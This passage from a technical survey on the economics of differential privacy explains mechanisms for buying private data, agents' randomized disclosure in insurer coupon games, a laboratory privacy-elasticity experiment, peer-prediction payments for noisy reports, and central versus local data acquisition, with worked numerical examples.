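The comparison allows the benchmark a much smaller error, which raises the benchmark's cost and makes the mechanism look better. The limit is also meaningless if v* is infinite. For example, if 5% of people are ill and all of them would refuse any sum, acceptance can't exceed 95%, and the surveyor will almost certainly keep raising the price. In the simple version she can also stop when her budget runs out, but then her sample contains no ill people.

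### The cost of being asked

A person who refuses an offer loses nothing in Fleischer and Lyu's design, but in Ligett and Roth's she can lose something without being paid for it, and she can't prevent this by avoiding the surveyor. If people could avoid the surveyor, those with the most to hide might do so, and the sample would be biased before the surveyor made any offers.

Suppose an ill woman in the last round of the example has a v of $350, and her decision reveals her health completely. Accepting $37.86 leaves her $32.14 worse off than if the surveyor had approached someone else, and refusing would leave her $35 worse off. A woman whose v is $400 refuses and can lose up to $40.

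Ligett and Roth therefore claim only a relaxed form of individual rationality. They limit the loss from refusing by using the refusal in a differentially private way. They argue that surveyors do approach people in public, and that some relaxation is necessary to avoid the impossibility theorem. Nissim and colleagues describe the mechanism as individually rational only for people who don't value their privacy too highly.

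The survey's differential privacy protects people from outsiders, who see the number of people approached, the prices and the noisy count. The surveyor sees every answer. From round 17 of the example onwards, each refusal proves to her that the person is ill, as a refusal of the single $32 offer did. Ligett and Roth's model doesn't count this as a privacy cost, because it measures only what others could learn from how the surveyor behaves and what she publishes.

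Ligett and Roth say their results hold for any correlation between costs and data, but Nissim and colleagues say the model effectively rules out arbitrary correlations by treating the loss from a person's decision separately from the loss from her data. The final estimate depends on decisions as well as data, since an ill woman who refuses lowers the count of ill people by one compared with accepting. Ligett and Roth add enough noise to hide that difference from outsiders, but in their model someone who refuses bears no cost from the estimate.

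## Why agents randomize their actions

In the surveys described so far, people give whichever answer suits them best, and the designer tries to limit what it reveals. But someone who knows that others will draw conclusions from her choice can also make it less revealing herself, by sometimes acting against her own preference. Chen, Sheffet and Vadhan study when this is worth doing. Their example is the car insurer from the first section, which offers each client a choice of two coupons. Only clients with poor eyesight want the eyewear coupon, and only those who love speed want the car race coupon. A request is honest if the client asks for the coupon she wants.

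### A built-in privacy cost

Suppose that a client's privacy cost is v·ε, as in Ghosh and Roth's model, but that ε is now the privacy level of her own strategy. If she turns out to have poor eyesight, she asks honestly with probability p, and if she turns out to love speed, she does so with probability q. Her expected utility is

U = D₀ρ₀p + D₁ρ₁q − v·ε

where D₀ and D₁ are the shares of clients with poor eyesight and with a love of speed, and ρ₀ and ρ₁ are the values of the right coupon to each. The wrong coupon is worth nothing.

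She never gains by making p and q unequal. Suppose that q is larger than p. Then the request for eyewear reveals more, and ε is ln[p ÷ (1 − q)]. As p rises with q fixed, the expected value of the coupon grows at a constant rate, while the privacy cost grows more and more slowly. The best p is therefore at one end of its range, either 1 − q or q. If p equals 1 − q, her request reveals nothing, so she might as well always ask for the same coupon. If p equals q, she is using randomized response.

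With p = q, let Y = D₀ρ₀ + D₁ρ₁ be the expected value of the right coupon. Her utility is then

U(p) = Yp − v ln[p ÷ (1 − p)]

Its derivative is Y − v ÷ [p(1 − p)], which is zero when p(1 − p) = v/Y. The solution above one half is

p* = ½ (1 + √(1 − 4v/Y))

Suppose the two types are equally common, the right coupon is worth $10 to either type, and v is $1. Then Y is $10, p* is about 0.887, and ε is about 2.06.

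| Strategy | Expected coupon value | Privacy cost | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask for the same coupon | $5.00 | $0 | $5.00 |
| Ask honestly 88.7% of the time | $8.87 | $2.06 | $6.81 |
| Always ask honestly | $10.00 | Unlimited | Unlimited loss |

A more valuable coupon makes her more honest. At $100, she asks honestly 99% of the time and accepts an ε of about 4.6. Below $4, the formula has no solution, and her best choice is to reveal nothing. If one type is much more common, always asking for that type's coupon becomes more attractive. With 80% of clients in one group and a $10 coupon, this gives her $8, compared with $6.81 from randomizing. She would prefer to randomize only if the coupon were worth more than about $20.

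This calculation assumes that she chooses her strategy before she knows her own type, although people usually know whether they have poor eyesight. Chen, Sheffet and Vadhan also treat the two types as separate players, each of whom chooses only her own probability. In the $10 example, any honesty rate from 90% to about 99.995% is then an equilibrium if both types use it. These rates are above 88.7% because a speed lover who becomes more honest also makes other clients' requests more revealing, and she ignores that harm. Everyone asking for the same coupon is also an equilibrium, because ε would become infinite if one type departed from it, even occasionally.

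### An opponent who profits from her type

Chen, Sheffet and Vadhan replace the term v·ε, which stands for harm that the client might suffer later, with a second stage that contains the harm itself. After seeing her request, the insurer takes an action, and the client pays him an amount that depends on his action and her true type. She now cares only about money and has no separate preference for privacy. The insurer knows how common each type is, and the two sides play an equilibrium.

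Chen, Sheffet and Vadhan analyse three payment rules. In the first two examples below, 60% of clients have poor eyesight and 40% love speed.

### Payment for an accurate belief

Under a proper scoring rule, the insurer states a probability x that the client loves speed, and he earns the most on average by stating what he believes. One such rule makes a speed lover pay 4x − 2x² dollars and a client with poor eyesight pay 2 − 2x² dollars.

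If the right coupon is worth $1, clients with poor eyesight ask honestly 87.5% of the time and speed lovers do so 56.25% of the time. After either request, the insurer is 75% sure that the client is the type who wants that coupon. A client with poor eyesight pays him $1.875 if she asks for the eyewear coupon and $0.875 if she asks for the race coupon. The honest request brings her a $1 coupon but costs her an extra $1, so she is equally well off with either request. The same is true of speed lovers, with the requests reversed.

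Chen, Sheffet and Vadhan prove that the two posteriors mirror each other in this way under any scoring rule that treats the types symmetrically, if both types place the same mid-range value on their coupon. With the rule above, the insurer's certainty after a request is (2 + ρ)/4, where ρ is the coupon's value in dollars, regardless of how common the types are. The strategy is not randomized response, because the two types are honest at different rates. Its privacy level is ln 4.5, or about 1.50, even though each request leaves the insurer with odds of only 3 to 1.

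In this example, agents randomize when the coupon is worth between $0.40 and $2. Above $2, everyone is honest. With a $0.20 coupon, the formula would give the insurer a 55% belief in poor eyesight after one request and 45% after the other. Both are below the prior of 60%, so they can't average to it, and no equilibrium with randomizing exists. Everyone asks for the eyewear coupon, and the insurer learns nothing.

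### Payment for a correct guess

Under a simpler rule, the insurer guesses the client's type and she pays him $1 if he is right. Suppose the eyewear coupon is worth $0.30 to clients with poor eyesight and the race coupon is worth $0.50 to speed lovers. In equilibrium:

- Every speed lover asks for the race coupon.
- One third of clients with poor eyesight ask for eyewear, and two thirds ask for the race coupon.
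- The insurer guesses poor eyesight after a request for eyewear. After a request for the race coupon, he guesses a love of speed 30% of the time and poor eyesight otherwise.

A client with poor eyesight loses $0.70 on average whichever coupon she asks for. Someone who asks for the race coupon is equally likely to be of either type, but anyone who asks for the eyewear coupon must have poor eyesight. The strategy's privacy level ε is therefore infinite, so a client with a built-in cost of v·ε would never use it.

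The insurer guesses correctly 60% of the time. He could do as well without offering coupons, by always guessing poor eyesight. The offer reduces the clients' average loss from $0.60 to $0.34.

Chen, Sheffet and Vadhan prove that if the two types value their coupons differently, at least one type doesn't randomize. Each client weighs the value of her coupon against the extra chance that an honest request leads to a correct guess, and she randomizes only if they are equal. The extra chance is the same for both types, so it can't equal two different coupon values. If the values are equal and below $1, there are infinitely many equilibria, including one where both types ask honestly 60% of the time.

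Chen, Sheffet and Vadhan then let the coupon's value vary from client to client, without the insurer knowing it. Each client now asks honestly if the coupon is worth more to her than a certain threshold, and otherwise asks for the coupon she doesn't want. If values vary evenly between $0 and $1 in both groups, the threshold is $0.40. No client randomizes, but 60% of each group ask honestly, so to the insurer it looks like randomized response with an ε of ln 1.5, or about 0.41. They suggest that a rule like this explains why people hide a medical condition from the public but answer their doctor's questions truthfully, since they have much more to gain from honesty with the doctor.

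### An option not to guess

Finally, the insurer may decline to guess. Suppose the two types are equally common, and he receives $1 from the client for a correct guess but pays her $3 for a wrong one. Without seeing her request, he would decline, because a guess would lose him $1 on average. He must be 75% sure of her type to break even on average.

In equilibrium, clients of both types ask honestly 75% of the time, which leaves the insurer indifferent between guessing and declining. This is randomized response with an ε of ln 3, or about 1.10. The insurer guesses the type that the request suggests with probability 25% if the coupon is worth $1 and 75% if it is worth $3. A more valuable coupon gives clients more reason to ask honestly, and more frequent guessing offsets this by increasing what they gain from misleading him.

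The client is therefore honest 75% of the time for any coupon worth less than $4, and always honest for any coupon worth more. Chen, Sheffet and Vadhan explain that when both players randomize in equilibrium, each does so in a way that makes the other indifferent, so the client's probabilities depend on the insurer's payoffs and not on her own.

This is the only one of the three rules under which randomized response can be the unique equilibrium when one type is more common than the other, and only if the payments for right and wrong guesses happen to balance the shares of the two types exactly. Otherwise, the two types randomize at different rates or at least one of them doesn't randomize.

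### Differential privacy as a model of behaviour

The table shows how often clients ask honestly when the two types are equally common and value their coupons equally. The built-in cost is $1 per unit of ε, and the payments are the same as in the examples above.

| Value of the right coupon | $1 | $3 | $5 | $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in cost v·ε | 50% | 50% | 72% | 89% |
| Payment for an accurate belief | 75% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
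| Option not to guess | 75% | 75% | 100% | 100% |

The stakes differ between the rows, so the patterns are directly comparable but the percentages are not. A client with a built-in cost becomes gradually more honest as the coupon's value rises, but never completely honest. In the games with an opponent, she is completely honest once the coupon is worth more than the insurer can take from her by learning her type. This is because the built-in cost, v·ε, grows without limit as her strategy approaches full disclosure, while the insurer's payments have a maximum.

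It is therefore safer to treat v·ε as an upper limit on harm, as Nissim and colleagues do, than as a prediction of what people will do. A designer who relies on the upper limit doesn't need to know how people would randomize. Chen, Sheffet and Vadhan report that they found no game in which a client without built-in privacy concerns fully imitates one who has them. On a poster about the work, they ask whether differential privacy is unsuited to how people think about privacy, and whether its focus on the worst case is the reason. Their games are small, though, with one client, two types and a coupon she receives immediately. They suggest studying a survey whose respondents benefit from accurate results, which is closer to the situation differential privacy was designed for.

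*Persuasive Privacy* (2026) derives definitions of privacy from a game. A sender who holds sensitive data designs a mechanism for releasing information, and a receiver who sees the output takes an action that affects the sender's privacy. The sender judges each mechanism by its worst outcome for privacy, so the approach is cautious like differential privacy, but it also makes the receiver's possible actions explicit.

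### Weighing usefulness against disclosure

It is often impossible to write down exactly what an opponent will do. A firm that bids repeatedly for advertising space, for example, knows that the auctioneer may use its bids to set higher minimum prices. If it changes its bidding to prevent this, the auctioneer can adapt again. Boursier and Perchet consider the best long-term strategy too hard to compute, so they use the amount of disclosure as a substitute for the harm that the auctioneer's response would cause. The agent chooses the strategy that minimises

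average loss of utility + λ × average KL divergence between posterior and prior

The weight λ is the amount of utility the agent will give up to avoid revealing one more nat of information. If λ is zero, she takes the best action for her type, which usually reveals her type. If λ is infinite, she takes the same action whatever her type, choosing the one that is best on average. In between, she reveals information only where doing so gains her at least λ in utility per nat. Under a fixed cap on disclosure, by contrast, she reveals as much as the cap allows, even when the last small amount gains her almost nothing.

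In the coupon example with equally common types, the best strategy under this cost is randomized response with

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−ρ/λ))

With a $10 coupon and a λ of $1, the client asks for the wrong coupon about once in 22,000 times, compared with about once in nine under the cost v·ε. She has little reason to hide her bit, because fully disclosing it costs her at most λ × ln 2, or $0.69. If λ were $5, she would ask honestly 88% of the time. Unlike under the cost v·ε, any coupon, however small, affects her behaviour. With a $1 coupon and a λ of $1, she asks honestly 73% of the time.

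The same formula with a λ of $1 describes the insurer's game under a logarithmic scoring rule, one of the rules that Chen, Sheffet and Vadhan analyze. In that game, seeing the request raises the insurer's average earnings by exactly the mutual information between type and request. The KL term is therefore the amount that an opponent who is paid for accurate beliefs can gain from seeing the request.

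Boursier and Perchet apply their method to a bidder in repeated second-price auctions. The values she places on advertising slots follow an exponential distribution, and her type is its average, which can take ten equally likely values between 0 and 1. She faces one honest competitor. A program searches for the best combination of bidding strategies for different values of λ:

- At a λ of about 0.001, she reveals her type almost completely.
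- At 0.01, she sometimes bids as neighbouring types would, so the auctioneer learns her approximate type. She reveals more if her average value is low, because her revenue then depends more on choosing the right strategy.
- Near 0.05, both her revenue and the amount she discloses drop sharply, and beyond that she bids in nearly the same way whatever her type.

The partially revealing strategy at 0.01 brings in 8% more revenue than the one that reveals nothing. The method finds a strategy for a given λ, but the bidder must still choose λ. To do so, she would need to estimate how much the auctioneer could gain from knowing her type. The search also finds only locally best strategies, so better ones may exist.

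### Noise in forecasts

People can also randomize a numerical action, not just a choice between two options. Elzayn and Schutzman (2019), in *Price of Privacy in the Keynesian Beauty Contest*, study a game in which each player wants her guess to be close to both the truth and the average guess. The name comes from Keynes's comparison of the stock market to a newspaper contest won by the readers who pick the most popular faces.

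For example, a firm might ask its employees to forecast sales of a new product. They all know a public forecast of 100 units, and one employee has a private forecast of 130. Suppose there are many employees, the public and private forecasts are equally reliable, and everyone cares equally about being right and about agreeing with colleagues. In equilibrium, each employee gives her private forecast a weight of one third and the public forecast two thirds, so this employee says 110. Anyone who knows the public forecast and the weights can work out from her answer that her private forecast is 130.

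If employees mind that their guesses reveal their private forecasts, the game has an equilibrium in which each adds random noise to the guess she would otherwise make. Her private forecast has a weight of only one third in her guess, so noise with a standard deviation of 5 units leaves an observer's estimate of that forecast uncertain by 15 units. The noise also makes her guess less accurate and farther from the others' guesses.

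Elzayn and Schutzman calculate this loss for the players and for someone who uses their guesses to estimate the truth. Both losses are high when players care strongly about privacy, and low when their private information is poor. The noise doesn't provide differential privacy, because private forecasts in the model can be arbitrarily far apart and the noise cannot hide such large differences.

### An experiment on whether people adjust

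All these models assume that people respond to how much their actions disclose. Dekel, Cummings and colleagues (2022), in *The Privacy Elasticity of Behavior*, tested this in a laboratory at Cornell University in 2019, with 328 people in 41 sessions of eight. In each of seven rounds, every participant divided $10 between herself and the group. Each dollar she gave to the group returned $0.30 to her and either $0.30 or $0.50 to each of the other seven people, depending on the session. She therefore earned the most by keeping all $10, even though the group as a whole earned the most when she gave it all.

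At the end, the researchers picked one round at random. Each participant stood and faced the group while an experimenter announced her contribution in that round. With a known probability r, which the researchers varied between rounds, a random whole number from 0 to 10 replaced the true amount in the announcement. This is a version of randomized response with eleven possible answers, and its ε is ln[(11 − 10r) ÷ r]. The researchers then paid everyone in sealed envelopes according to the true contributions.

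| Probability of a random number | ε | Average share of the $10 given |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 30.9% |
| 95% | 0.46 | 32.1% |
| 75% | 1.54 | 37.0% |
| 50% | 2.49 | 36.8% |
| 25% | 3.53 | 41.3% |
| 5% | 5.35 | 44.5% |
| 0% | Infinite | 46.9% |

Participants gave about 50% more when the announcement was exact than when it was pure noise. Dekel and colleagues estimate the privacy elasticity, the percentage change in behaviour when e^ε rises by 1%, at 0.07 (standard error 0.01), so raising ε by one unit increases contributions by about 7%. The price elasticity was −0.23, so one more unit of ε has about the same estimated effect as making it a quarter cheaper to give money to the others.

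In the first round, participants did not yet know that the privacy level would change, so they could not have been reacting to a difference between rounds. The estimate from that round alone is 0.06, though its standard error of 0.03 makes it much less precise. Participants also seem to have understood the noise, since they answered 85% of the comprehension questions correctly on the first attempt.

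The experiment shows that people change what they do depending on how visible it is. It doesn't show that they randomize, because the researchers added the noise. The smooth rise in the average contribution is also consistent with threshold rules, since the average would rise gradually if each person switched to a larger contribution at a different ε.

The results do count against a cost that depends only on the ε of the announcement, because such a cost would give a participant no reason to change what she does, as in the street-corner survey. A cost that grows without limit in ε also fits poorly, since removing the last 5% chance of a random number raised contributions by only about 2.5 percentage points, a statistically insignificant change.

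Dekel and colleagues also apply the elasticity to a firm that wants to know what share of its devices have a defect. Each owner decides whether to let her device send a report protected by randomized response. More noise makes each report less informative but persuades more owners to take part. If the firm cares only about accuracy, it should add noise only if a 1% rise in e^ε drives away more than 1% of participants. If it drives away 2%, the best e^ε is 3, which makes 75% of reports true. The elasticity in the laboratory was far below 1, although the experiment measured contributions, not willingness to take part. If participation responded as weakly, such a firm would have no reason of its own to offer any privacy.

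*Privacy Elasticity* (Dekel, Cummings and colleagues, 2026) discusses an objection to its measure. The measure treats a rise in risk from one in a million to two in a million as equal to a rise from 10% to 20%, but people may care more about the absolute change. The paper argues that companies and statistical agencies already use ε widely, so it is useful to know how people respond to it, and that experiments with a known starting risk could help settle the question. It also predicts weaker responses outside the laboratory for now, because many people don't know how much privacy protection their data has.

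## Payments that buy a chosen level of disclosure

In the coupon example, clients decided how much to disclose in response to incentives that existed for other reasons. A data collector can also design the incentives so that each person's best choice is to disclose as much as the collector needs. Wang and colleagues study how little a collector can pay to do this when people don't trust it and add noise to their own reports. The noise can suit the collector too, because it leaves less to protect. Some firms that collect browsing histories prefer not to hold raw records that a court could subpoena.

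### A hidden state and noisy reports

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new medicine works, so it asks patients whether they felt better after taking it. Whether the medicine works is the hidden state. Each patient's experience is her private bit, which Wang and colleagues call her signal. The signal matches the state with probability θ, which is above one half. If θ is 0.8, each patient has an 80% chance of feeling better if the medicine works and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Given the state, the patients' signals are independent.

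Each patient says she felt better, says she didn't, or declines to answer. Her strategy has a privacy level ε, and she bears a privacy cost g(ε), which is zero at ε = 0 and rises at a constant or increasing rate. The company knows g, but it sees only the reports and can't tell how much noise anyone added. It can base each payment on all the reports. Payments can't be negative, because the company can't fine survey respondents.

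### Why covering the cost is not enough

Suppose the privacy cost is $1 per unit of ε and the company wants reports with an ε of 1. A patient who uses randomized response at this level tells the truth 73% of the time and bears a cost of $1. If the company paid $1 to everyone who answered, she could answer by coin toss, reveal nothing and keep the dollar. The payment has to make an ε of 1 better for her than any other level, so it has to depend on how accurate her report is.

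It helps to start with an imaginary payer who already knows whether the medicine works. He pays a patient B dollars if her report matches the state and nothing otherwise. Suppose that the two states are equally likely and that she tells the truth with probability p. Her report then matches the state with probability (1 − θ) + (2θ − 1)p, which is 0.2 + 0.6p in this example. As ε rises, p rises at the rate p(1 − p). She stops at the chosen ε if one more small step would add as much to her privacy cost as to her expected payment:

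B × (2θ − 1) × p(1 − p) = g′(ε)

Her marginal cost, g′(ε), is $1. With ε = 1, the equation gives B = 1 ÷ (0.6 × 0.197), or about $8.48. The table shows what she would earn at different privacy levels.

| Her ε | Truthful reports | Reports that match the state | Expected payment | Privacy cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | $4.24 | $0 | $4.24 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 57% | $4.86 | $0.50 | $4.36 |
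| 1 | 73% | 64% | $5.41 | $1.00 | $4.41 |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | $6.18 | $2.00 | $4.18 |
| 3 | 95% | 77% | $6.54 | $3.00 | $3.54 |

The payer therefore spends $5.41 on a disclosure that costs her $1. Most of the difference arises because she could earn $4.24 by answering at random. If he could fine people, he could subtract $4.41 from both payments, and she would gain $4.06 for a match and lose $4.41 for a mismatch. Her best choice would still be an ε of 1, but the average payment would fall to $1.

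### The lowest possible payment

Multiplying B by the probability of a match gives the expected payment for any ε and θ. Wang and colleagues prove that no payment rule without fines can buy a privacy level of ε for less. If V(ε) is the smallest payment that can buy it, then

V(ε) ≥ g′(ε) × (e^ε + 1)/e^ε × [ θ(e^ε + 1)/(2θ − 1) − 1 ]

The proof must cover every strategy and payment rule. It first shows that, whatever the payments, a patient's best strategy is either to ignore her signal or to use randomized response, as it was for the client with a built-in privacy cost.

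She gains nothing by sometimes declining to answer. If she answered more often and kept her answers in the same proportions, she would earn at least as much and reveal no more. She also gains nothing by using more noise for one signal than for the other. Suppose she says "better" 90% of the time if she felt better and 70% of the time if she didn't. A report of "not better" is then three times as likely if she didn't feel better, so ε is ln 3. She would give the same answers if she used randomized response with 75% honesty two times in five and always said "better" the other three times. Her expected payment is therefore a weighted average of what these two strategies pay. If randomized response pays at least as much as always saying "better", she should use it all the time, since its ε is also ln 3. Otherwise, she should always say "better" and lose no privacy.

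The second part of the proof replaces any payment rule with one that the imaginary payer could use. For each report and state, he pays the patient the average of what the original rule would pay her. Given the state, the other patients' reports are independent of hers, so every strategy earns her the same average payment under both rules. His cheapest rule pays nothing for a mismatch, because her incentive depends on how much more she earns from a match than from a mismatch. If he paid for mismatches, he would have to raise the reward for matches by the same amount.

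If one state is more likely, he pays less for matching it. For example, if there is a 70% chance that the medicine works, he pays $6.06 for a correct "better" and $14.13 for a correct "not better". A patient who always gives the same answer then earns $4.24 on average, whichever answer it is. The expected payment at an ε of 1 is still $5.41.

Under this formula, the price depends on the quality of the signals. If θ were 0.6, an ε of 1 would cost $13.89, because even an honest report would often fail to match the state. If θ were 0.95, it would cost $4.00.

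As ε falls to zero, the price approaches a positive limit, 2g′(0) ÷ (2θ − 1), which is $3.33 in this example. To make a patient disclose even a tiny amount, the payer must offer a reward large enough to outweigh a marginal cost of $1 per unit of ε, and the patient can win that reward half the time by guessing. The limit is zero if the marginal privacy cost is zero at ε = 0, as it is when the privacy cost is proportional to ε².

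### Paying for agreement with the majority

The company can't use this rule because it doesn't know the state, which is what it is paying to learn. Wang and colleagues replace the state with the best available estimate of it, the majority report of the other participants. Paying people according to how their reports compare with other people's is called peer prediction. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced it for feedback that nobody can check.

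In the medicine example, the company pays a patient only if her report matches the majority of the other patients' reports. The majority is sometimes wrong, so the reward has to be larger than the imaginary payer's. If the majority is right with probability β and the two states are equally likely, the company pays $8.48 ÷ (2β − 1) for a match. With this reward, an ε of 1 is a patient's best choice as long as the others choose it too.

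| Patients | Chance that the majority of the others is right | Reward for a match | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | $30.57 | $16.46 |
| 10 | 81% | $13.74 | $8.04 |
| 100 | 99.8% | $8.52 | $5.43 |

No real payment rule can reach $5.41 exactly, because it will sometimes reward a wrong report. But the gap shrinks exponentially with the number of patients, falling by a factor of more than 50 between 100 patients and 200. If the company knows each person's cost function, it can also buy from people whose cost functions differ, by using each person's own marginal cost in her reward.

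Besides the honest equilibrium, there is another in which all 100 patients always say they feel better. Each then matches the majority every time, collects $8.52 and bears no privacy cost. In the equilibrium the company wants, each nets only $4.43. Wang and colleagues' V(ε) is the price of an equilibrium with the right level of disclosure, but the payment rule doesn't make people choose that equilibrium over the more profitable one.

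*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, describes an experiment in which respondents recruited online played a simple peer prediction game repeatedly and soon coordinated on untruthful reports that paid more. The researchers had shown them their potential earnings, and repeated play gave them a chance to coordinate, which respondents to a single survey wouldn't have. The review also reports a comparison in which people answered truthfully more often with no incentive to be honest than with peer prediction rewards.

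The calculations above assume that people care only about their average earnings. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, point out that this is often false, either because people's utility isn't linear in money or because the organiser uses a non-linear payment rule. They propose a stronger standard, under which honesty gives at least as high a chance of reaching any given score as any other strategy. They find that no existing peer prediction mechanism meets it without strong assumptions, and design one that does for yes-or-no signals. Even this standard would not be enough for a collector that wants a particular ε. A patient who values the eighth dollar less than the first would still prefer a match to a mismatch, but she would choose an ε below 1.

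### Reports based on friends' signals

Akbay, Wang and Zhang (2019), in *Impact of Social Learning on Privacy-Preserving Data Collection*, extend the model so that each person also sees noisy copies of her friends' signals. If enough of these copies agree, her best strategy can be to report the majority value and ignore her own signal. Her report then reveals nothing about her own signal, so she loses no privacy, but it still helps the collector learn the state. If the copies are divided, she uses randomized response on her own signal. A simple majority is enough when the copies are noiseless, and she needs a larger one when they are noisier.

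Akbay and colleagues find that this can lower the collector's total payment substantially. Their model leaves out any harm to the friends, whose signals now influence someone else's report. They argue that the harm is negligible, because an observer could learn one friend's noisy signal only if he knew all the other friends' signals and those were tied. They leave it to future work to model people who mind this leakage.

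### Buying from a trusted collector

*Buying Private Data without Verification* studies the opposite case, in which people trust the surveyor with their answers but not outsiders or each other. People can still lie or refuse, and the surveyor still can't check their answers. The surveyor now adds noise to what it releases, which includes the payments as well as the published statistic. Ordinary peer prediction compares each person with one randomly chosen partner, so a respondent who knew the rule and her own answer could work out her partner's answer from her payment.

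The mechanism therefore compares each person with a noisy total:

1. Each person reports her bit, such as whether she has an infection. The surveyor counts anyone who declines as a "no".
2. The surveyor adds random noise with a typical size of 1/ε to the number of people who say yes, and publishes the resulting share.
3. She converts each person's answer into a prediction of the share among everyone else. For example, if nobody knows how widespread the infection is, an infected person might expect 40% of the others to have it, and an uninfected person 10%.
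4. She pays each participant according to how well this prediction fits the noisy share of the others. The payment comes from a Brier score, a proper scoring rule like those in the insurer's game.

The mechanism satisfies joint differential privacy, which applies the usual limit to everything that others can see, including the published share and their own payments. It excludes a person's own payment, because a payment that stayed nearly the same whatever she said couldn't reward honesty. Anyone who sees her payment can learn about her data from it, so the surveyor has to keep it confidential.

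The surveyor chooses a threshold v* for the privacy cost per unit of ε, then scales the scores so that, on average, an honest answer earns at least εv* and a lie earns nothing or less. Anyone whose v is below the threshold then does best by taking part and telling the truth, if the others below it do the same. People above it may do anything, so the surveyor chooses a threshold that covers nearly everyone. Payments can also be negative. With the predictions above and a threshold that covers 95% of people, an honest uninfected person would owe money if more than 35% of the others reported an infection. The surveyor could prevent this by adding a fixed sum to every payment.

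The two predictions have to differ, just as θ has to exceed one half in Wang and colleagues' model. If everyone already knew how common the infection was and people caught it independently, a person could learn nothing about the others from her own health. Both predictions would be the same, so the surveyor couldn't reward honesty by comparing answers.

### A total that falls as the population grows

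Suppose the surveyor wants an estimate within 10 percentage points of the truth at least 95% of the time. Suppose also that, almost certainly, at least 95% of people have a v of at most $50. One person's answer matters less in a larger survey, so the ε she needs is inversely proportional to the number of people. How the total payment changes with the number of people depends on which model of the privacy cost is right. The table shows upper limits on the total for two of the models from earlier sections.

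| People surveyed | ε | Cost of up to v·ε | Cost that depends on the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.074 | $5,500 | $1,630 |
| 10,000 | 0.0074 | $5,500 | $163 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000074 | $5,500 | $1.63 |

If the surveyor knows only that a person's privacy cost is at most v·ε, each payment falls in inverse proportion to the number of people, so the total stays the same. In Chen and colleagues' outcome-based model, the expected privacy cost that a person could avoid by lying is at most 4vε², so the payments can shrink with ε² and the total tends to zero as the number of people grows.

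*Truthful Linear Regression* (Cummings, Ioannidis and Ligett, 2015) gets the same effect for a harder task. The analyst wants to know how characteristics he can check, such as medical examination results, predict something only the respondents know, such as their habits. Fitting such a model with differential privacy biases the estimate, which disturbs the incentives in the earlier mechanism, and the paper's payment rule corrects for this. If each person's privacy cost is at most vε², the error and the total payment both tend to zero as the population grows, while most people take part and have almost nothing to gain by lying.

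Both papers note that the total would not vanish if each contact had a fixed cost. At 10 cents per person, for example, surveying a million people would cost $100,000 before any payment for privacy.

### Why distrust keeps the total up

When people don't trust the collector, a larger population doesn't help in this way. A patient reveals her information when she submits her report, and how much it reveals about her doesn't depend on how many others take part. The company needs a certain amount of evidence about the state and has to buy that evidence report by report.

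Wang and colleagues work out the cheapest combination of ε and number of people. They measure the evidence in a report by its Chernoff information, which determines how fast the chance of a wrong conclusion falls as reports accumulate. They choose the ε that gives the most evidence per dollar, then buy reports from as few people as the accuracy target allows. The total payment exceeds the minimum by at most about one person's payment.

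In the medicine example, the best ε is about 1.7. To keep the chance of a wrong conclusion below 1%, the company should pay 48 patients about $9.25 each, or $444 in total. If it bought an ε of 0.1 instead, each report would cost $3.44 but contain about 1/200 as much evidence, so the company would need more than 10,000 patients, at a total cost of about $35,000.

Ghosh and Roth's auction, by contrast, buys a tiny ε from nearly everyone. That works for a trusted analyst because he adds noise to the total only once, however many people he includes, whereas an untrusted collector receives separate noise in every report.

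A different cost function wouldn't change this. If the privacy cost were proportional to ε², the price of a very small ε would fall in proportion to ε. But the evidence in each report would fall in proportion to ε², so halving ε would require four times as many people at half the price, which would double the total payment.

### Central and local privacy with unknown costs

Wang and colleagues assume that the collector knows how much each person minds disclosure. Fallah, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022) drop this assumption in *Optimal and Differentially Private Data Acquisition*, which compares trusted and untrusted collectors. The collector is a platform that wants to estimate an average, such as the typical response to a treatment, from data that users can't falsify. Each user has a private cost c per unit of ε, and the platform knows only how these costs are distributed. It chooses each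 user's ε and payment to minimise the sum of its squared error and its total payments.

In the central setting, the platform holds the data and adds noise once, to a weighted average. In the local setting, each user's data receives its own noise before the platform sees it. For the same ε, local noise makes the estimate much less accurate, as it did when 1,000 people reported their health.

In the central setting, a platform can sometimes get a more accurate estimate by using less disclosure than people allow. Suppose 10,000 people each have a number between 0 and 1, with a variance of 0.25. 9,900 of them accept an ε of 0.01 and the other 100 accept an ε of 1. If the platform weights each person by the ε she accepts, those 100 people get half of the total weight, and the standard error of the average is 0.026. If it gives everyone the same weight and an ε of 0.01, the standard error is 0.015,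 and the 100 get more privacy than they asked for.

Users could overstate their costs to get more money. To prevent this, the platform must never give a higher ε to someone who states a higher cost, and it must pay each person

cost × ε(cost) + the sum of ε(z) over all higher costs z

Suppose the platform gives an ε of 0.2 to people whose cost per unit of ε is up to $5, an ε of 0.1 to those with a cost between $5 and $10, and nothing to the rest. Someone with a cost of $3 receives 0.60 + 0.40 + 0.50 = $1.50, and someone with a cost of $7 receives 0.70 + 0.30 = $1.00. The person with a cost of $3 makes a profit of $0.90, but would make only $0.70 by claiming a cost of $7. In Fallah and colleagues' model, users also benefit from a better estimate, so the platform can subtract this benefit from the payment if it withholds the estimate from people who don't take part.

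As in Ghosh and Roth's auction, the extra profit arises because the buyer doesn't know people's costs. The $4.41 surplus in the medicine example arose instead because the company couldn't see the noise, though it knew the cost. Fallah and colleagues avoid the problem of hidden noise by assuming the platform receives data with exactly the agreed noise, even in the local setting.

The platform is never worse off in the central setting, because it can reproduce any local mechanism with the same ε for every user and no more error. Users are not always better off in the local setting. In a large group, someone whose cost is slightly above other people's may have an ε of zero in the local setting, because the platform doesn't use her data, but a positive ε in the central one. Leaving her out of a central average would increase everyone else's weight, which would raise their ε and the payments they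 need. In the local setting, a person's ε depends only on the noise in her own report, so leaving someone out doesn't change anyone else's ε.

### Recent mechanisms

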